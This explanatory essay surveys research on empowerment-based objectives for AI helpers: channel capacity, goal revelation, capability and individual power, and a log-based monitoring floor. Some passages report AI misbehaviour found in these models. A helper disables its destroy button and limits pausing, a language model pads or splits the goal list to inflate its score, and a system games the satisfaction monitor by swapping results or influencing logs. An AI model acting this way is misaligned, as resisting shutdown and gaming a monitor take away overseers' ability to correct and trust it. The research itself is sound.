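A helper could score its plans by how many goals they would let a person attain, rather than leaving this to a test afterwards. That would take away its reason to install useless switches. It would also help with controls that work perfectly but the person doesn't understand, which get as high an empowerment score as any others.

### A shuffled keyboard

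Suppose a helper shuffles which letter each key on a keyboard types but leaves the old labels on the keys. Each of the 26 keys still types a different letter, so the capacity from keys to letters is log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, both before and after the shuffle. But someone who tries to write a message now gets gibberish.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, use a shuffled keyboard to explain why an interface shouldn't maximise influence alone. They study interfaces that turn a person's signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, into the actions of a machine. The interface starts without knowing what the signals mean or what the person is trying to do. Their remedy relies on an assumption about behaviour: people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive, because a confusing one makes them guess or try things out. If s is the state of the world before a command,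 x the command and s′ the state afterwards, the score is

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = I(x; (s, s′))

The term I(x; s′ | s) measures how much the command affects what happens next. The added term, I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x|s), is high when the person gives many different commands overall but a predictable one in each situation. Without the H(x) part, an interface could score well by frustrating people until they always gave the same command.

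With this remedy, the score differs between a skilled user and a confused one only if confusion also changes how often people use each command or makes some commands lose their effect. In the sum, H(x|s) cancels out and leaves H(x) − H(x|s, s′). On a shuffled keyboard, the letter on the screen always identifies the key the person pressed, so the last term is zero and the score is just H(x), the variety of keys pressed. Suppose the keyboard has only the letters A and B, and the text has equally many of each. A typist who copies it without mistakes scores 1 bit on the added term and zero on the other. Someone who hits keys at random scores zero on the added term and 1 bit on the other, so both total 1 bit.

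In practice, the score often tracked success. Reddy and colleagues computed it for about 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, steered a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. The score predicted how well people did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In every setting, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score.

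In one set of Lunar Lander data, high scores at first correlated with poor results. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured influence on the end of the game instead. They could see the problem only because they knew the true results, and they call the choice of time span, which is the horizon problem again, the main limit on how widely the method applies.

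They also had 12 people steer a cursor while the interface rotated their mouse movements by an unknown angle. The interface tried up to 30 angles per person, for ten attempts each, and used the information score to choose the next angle. People got much closer to their targets than with random angles, and the score correlated strongly with their success (0.87). One reason may be that people using an awkward angle sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have no effect.

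The interface usually settled on an angle near 0°, where the cursor moved with the mouse, or near 180°, where it moved the opposite way. Participants described the reversed mouse as fairly easy to get used to, and angles near 90° as the hardest. The score therefore led to controls that people could learn, but it could not favor the normal direction over the reversed one. Participants agreed more strongly that this system improved over time than that the random one did (5.83 against 3.33 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their control slightly higher (4.92 against 4.08), but that difference was not statistically significant.

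### Revealing a goal without attaining it

Goal revelation, the information that events carry about what a person wants, has the same blind spot. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this in the proposition that follows their toggle board. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and the interface delivers the one they pursue 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. An onlooker learns the goal whenever the interface works and nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If the results are swapped, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits.

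| | Original interface | Swapped interface |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Probability of attaining the goal | 90% | 0% |

An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted. The proof works for any number of goals, as long as the swap moves every goal and, before the swap, pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident. So a measure that ignores which result belongs to which goal cannot guarantee that people attain any of their goals.

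The proposition assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap would ask for the opposite of what they wanted and again succeed 90% of the time, much as the participants in the cursor study learned to use a reversed mouse. The harm a swap does therefore depends on whether the person knows about it and can adjust, and a measure of attainment has to take this into account.

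### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham build such a measure in two steps. They treat a goal g as a set of states of the world, namely all those in which the person has what they wanted. The person's capability C(s, g) in the current state s is then

- 1 if s already belongs to g,
- 0 if s doesn't belong to g and nothing more can happen,
- γ × E[C(s′, g)] in all other cases.

In the last line, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number below 1 such as 0.99, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. The average assumes that the person is pursuing g, that other people act as the helper's model predicts, and that the helper follows its own plans.

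Suppose a person wants to be in the garden, which is two steps away. The first step is through a door that opens nine times in ten and otherwise jams permanently. The person's capability is 0.99 from the hallway behind the door and 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.88, from the starting point. Capability is thus a probability of success with a small deduction for delay. Heitzig and Potham derive its general shape from six requirements and then choose the simplest formula that meets them. They call this choice pragmatic.

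Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum includes every goal, whether or not the person currently has it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable outcomes. If we ignore delay, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, for any ζ. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals would also have 1 bit if ζ were 1, but with ζ = 2 they have log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

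Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it treats the person and chance symmetrically. A person who can choose any of four outcomes has 2 bits. If chance picks one of the four regardless of what the person does, each capability is ¼ and the total is −2 bits. If the result is fixed in advance, neither the person nor chance affects it, and the total is zero. In the full design, the current state always belongs to at least one goal on the list, which keeps the total from falling below zero.

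This measure distinguishes cases that empowerment and goal revelation do not. With ζ = 2, the original interface in the last example gives 0.70 bits, while the swapped one adds nothing to the sum. The shuffled keyboard scores badly for someone who types by the labels and well for someone who has learned the new layout, provided the helper knows which kind of user it is helping.

### Asking again and labelling the buttons

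Because capability depends on what people would really do, a helper that maximises it has to allow for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham work through the case of a person who wants a robot to do one of two things and gives the wrong command with probability ε. The robot decides beforehand how often it will ask for confirmation. If the person contradicts themselves, they start again, and if they make the same mistake every time, the robot does the wrong thing. Let k be the number of times the person has to give the same answer, including the original command. The capability for either goal is

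C = γᵏ (1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

With γ = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, this value is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks back once and 0.958 if it asks back twice, so the robot asks once. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity is calculated as if people use their options perfectly.

How many times the robot should ask back depends on how the model counts delay and on the error rate the robot assumes. With the same numbers, the robot asked back twice in the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's model, because that version didn't count the delay in the final, successful round. A robot that believes the person errs once in a hundred commands obeys at once, since obeying scores 0.980 and asking scores slightly less. If the person actually errs one time in ten, they get the wrong thing 10% of the time instead of about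 1%.

These figures are also for a robot that cares only about the person's present power. If it also cares about later power, it asks more often, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts. The reason to postpone a landing in Lunar Lander therefore still applies, but more weakly. The robot does eventually obey, since otherwise the person couldn't attain either goal.

Commitments address the problem of controls that mean nothing to the person. Suppose a robot can do the washing-up or the laundry, and the person can press one of two buttons. As long as the robot reacts to each button consistently, the channel from the buttons to the chores has a capacity of 1 bit with or without labels. Heitzig and Potham get three different scores. With ζ = 2 and no delay, they are:

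- 1 bit if the robot commits itself to a meaning for each button and the person always presses the right one,
- 0 bits if the robot simply does the washing-up, because one goal is then certain and the other impossible,
- −1 bit if the robot has a secret plan for each button, because the person has to guess and each goal succeeds half the time.

Unlabelled buttons are the worst of these options, although they give the person real influence over what happens. Labels are worthwhile only if the person can use them. Labelled buttons are better than doing the washing-up if the person presses the right one more than about 71% of the time.

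In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for one perfectly rational person who considers possible anything the robot hasn't ruled out. Committing at the start to the plan the robot would have followed anyway never hurts such a person and usually helps them. A real robot's plans are too complicated to announce in full. For a robot with a limited number of buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping the possible goals and giving each button a plan that serves one group well.

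The objective can also lead a robot to resist being switched off. In another of their models, the robot can disable a button that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power. Whether it leaves the pause button working depends on how often it expects the person to press it and how much it believes its help is worth. In their example, a robot that values its help at 10 bits keeps the pause button if it expects to be paused less than about once in 11 steps. If it believed its help was worth twice as much, it would tolerate only about half as many pauses, so a robot that overrates its own usefulness is harder to switch off.

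### An experiment with a key and a door

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small grid world. The simulated person wants to reach a green square but can't open the locked door in the way. The robot doesn't know about the square, and its list of possible goals contains every open cell. It learns by trial and error, with an earlier form of individual power as its reward. The computer first learns how the person would behave for each goal, then keeps that behaviour fixed while the robot learns its own.

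The researchers trained the robot five times from different random starting points. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step aside so that the person could get through. Nobody rewarded it separately for any of these steps. Stepping aside is the most telling, because a robot rewarded only for opening doors would have no reason to do it.

The experiment shows that a simple learning method can find helpful behaviour with this objective. It provides little evidence about whether the objective is better than empowerment, because opening the door also increases the number of places the person can reach, and the experiment did not compare the robot with another helper. It also does not test what happens when the robot's model is wrong, because the simulated person acted exactly as the model predicted.

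### How many options to offer

A wrong model can still do a good deal of damage, as the choice of a menu shows. Suppose a person picks from k options, each of which attains a different goal. Heitzig and Potham assume that the person chooses the right one with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β is the person's rationality. With only two options, this is the same formula as in the earlier example of rationality. The sum in individual power has k equal terms, one for each goal on the menu, so

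I = log₂ (k × p^ζ)

Another option adds a term to the sum but lowers p for all the others. The best length is where these effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and solving for k gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and β = 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number of options is 6. A helper that maximised empowerment would keep adding options indefinitely, because log₂ k increases with k.

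Now suppose that the person's rationality is 2 but the helper believes it is 3. The formula then gives 19 options.

| | 6 options | 19 options |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the helper's model (β = 3) | 80% | 53% |
| Individual power in the helper's model | 1.94 bits | 2.40 bits |
| Actual success rate (β = 2) | 60% | 29% |
| Actual individual power | 1.09 bits | 0.69 bits |

The helper expects to add almost half a bit but instead takes away 0.4 bits. A person who wants something that was already on the short menu now gets it less than half as often. The opposite mistake is about as bad. A helper that believes β is 1 would offer only two options. The person would pick the right one 88% of the time but would have only 0.63 bits, because everything else they might want is missing.

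These success rates assume that the person's goal is on the menu. If the person were equally likely to want any of the 19 things, they would get what they wanted only 19% of the time with a menu of six, compared with 29% with the long menu. Individual power is still higher for the short menu, because with ζ = 2 a few fairly reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. The formula assumes this preference, which the person might not share. The model also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting and that all menus of the same length are equally hard to use. Most people would choose correctly from 19 options in alphabetical order much more than 29% of the time.

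Using individual power instead of empowerment therefore changes what the helper's model must get right. To compute empowerment, a helper must know everything the person could do, but not how well they choose. Computing capability requires it to predict how the person would pursue each goal on the list, including goals it has never seen them have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their guarantees hold for the person in the model, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

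### Choosing which goals count

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what language models represent about human goals in general, so that they would not need data about the particular person. But they warn that the list may, by mistake or through manipulation, split some goals into many more variants than others, which can distort the measure.

Suppose the list has one entry for being in the kitchen and eight for being in different parts of the garden. If the helper can open only one of the two doors, opening the garden door gives 3 bits and opening the kitchen door gives zero. A list with eight kitchen activities and one entry for the garden would reverse this, even though the person and the house are the same.

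A helper with any influence over the list could exploit this. If a language model proposes the goals and its training also rewards high power scores, that training would encourage it to split the goals that are easy to serve into ever finer ones. It could also add goals that the person has already attained. With 100 of these on the list, opening all four rooms on the toggle board raises the score by only 0.06 bits, from log₂ 100 to log₂ 104. A helper that maximises softly would then be almost as likely to leave the doors closed as to open them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also write that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of goals, and they refer to a companion manuscript for a possible fix.

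Heitzig and Potham propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody can choose which goals to list, or split or pad the list. If different routes can lead to the same state, each possible course of events counts as a separate goal. But the problem with the toggles returns, because every way of flipping them is now something the person might want. Over three steps, with γ close to 1 and a person who makes no mistakes, there are 585 possible courses of events of any length with the toggles working and 16 with the rooms open. That is 9.19 bits with the toggles and 4 with the rooms, almost the same as the 9 and 3.70 bits of empowerment that led the helper to lock the rooms.

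Another option is to give plausible goals more weight, which the two researchers tried in one of their 2025 examples. In the later paper, they also consider having the robot start with no beliefs about what a person wants and update the weights as it watches. The faster it learns, the more it resembles an ordinary assistant that infers a goal and pursues it. Weighting goals this way would keep toggles and padding from dominating the score, but it reintroduces the risk of inferring the wrong goal, as when the rival helper in the block puzzle put a block on top of the goal.

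### A check that uses only the logs

Once people are using a system, its operators can look at what actually happened instead of relying on the helper's predictions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formula for this, the satisfaction floor. It requires a log divided into sessions, in each of which a person pursues one of N goals, and two numbers from that log:

- P, the share of sessions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing,
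- K, the average number of goals on the list that came true in a session, whether or not the person was pursuing them.

If events had nothing to do with what people wanted, they would attain their goals at a rate of K/N. The floor measures how far the real rate is from this one:

goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

If there are four goals and an average of one comes true per session, a success rate of 90% gives a floor of 1.37 bits, the same as the earlier one. If the success rate fell to 60% over a year, the floor would drop to 0.40 bits. If an average of two goals came true per session, a success rate of 90% would give only 0.53 bits, because more of the successes could be accidental. Unlike the earlier floor, this one works when several goals can come true together, and it doesn't require probabilities for goals that people aren't pursuing. Operators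 can therefore use it to watch for a gradual loss of control among a system's users.

The formula measures the distance from chance in either direction, so a system that reliably does the wrong thing also gets a positive floor. In the example with two goals and swapped results, the original interface has a floor of 0.65 bits, while the swapped one has a floor of 0.86 bits even though nobody ever attains their goal with it. An operator has to check that P is above K/N before treating a positive floor as a good result.

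A system trained to raise this floor could learn to swap people's results. Even if it were rewarded only for success above chance, it could steer people towards requests that are easy to fulfil, or influence the record of what they were trying to do. The log would then show more success even though people were no better able to get what they originally wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write, "Rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". They want the floor to be used as a monitor, separate from whatever the system learns from.

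Used that way, it still depends on how the operator records the goals. Someone has to list the goals, label which one each person was pursuing, and decide where one session ends and the next begins. The theorem also assumes that all N goals are equally common, which is seldom true of real requests. A log contains only the goals that people pursued. If a wheelchair user stops trying to reach the upper floor because the lift is always broken, the log no longer gains those failures, and the success rate goes up.
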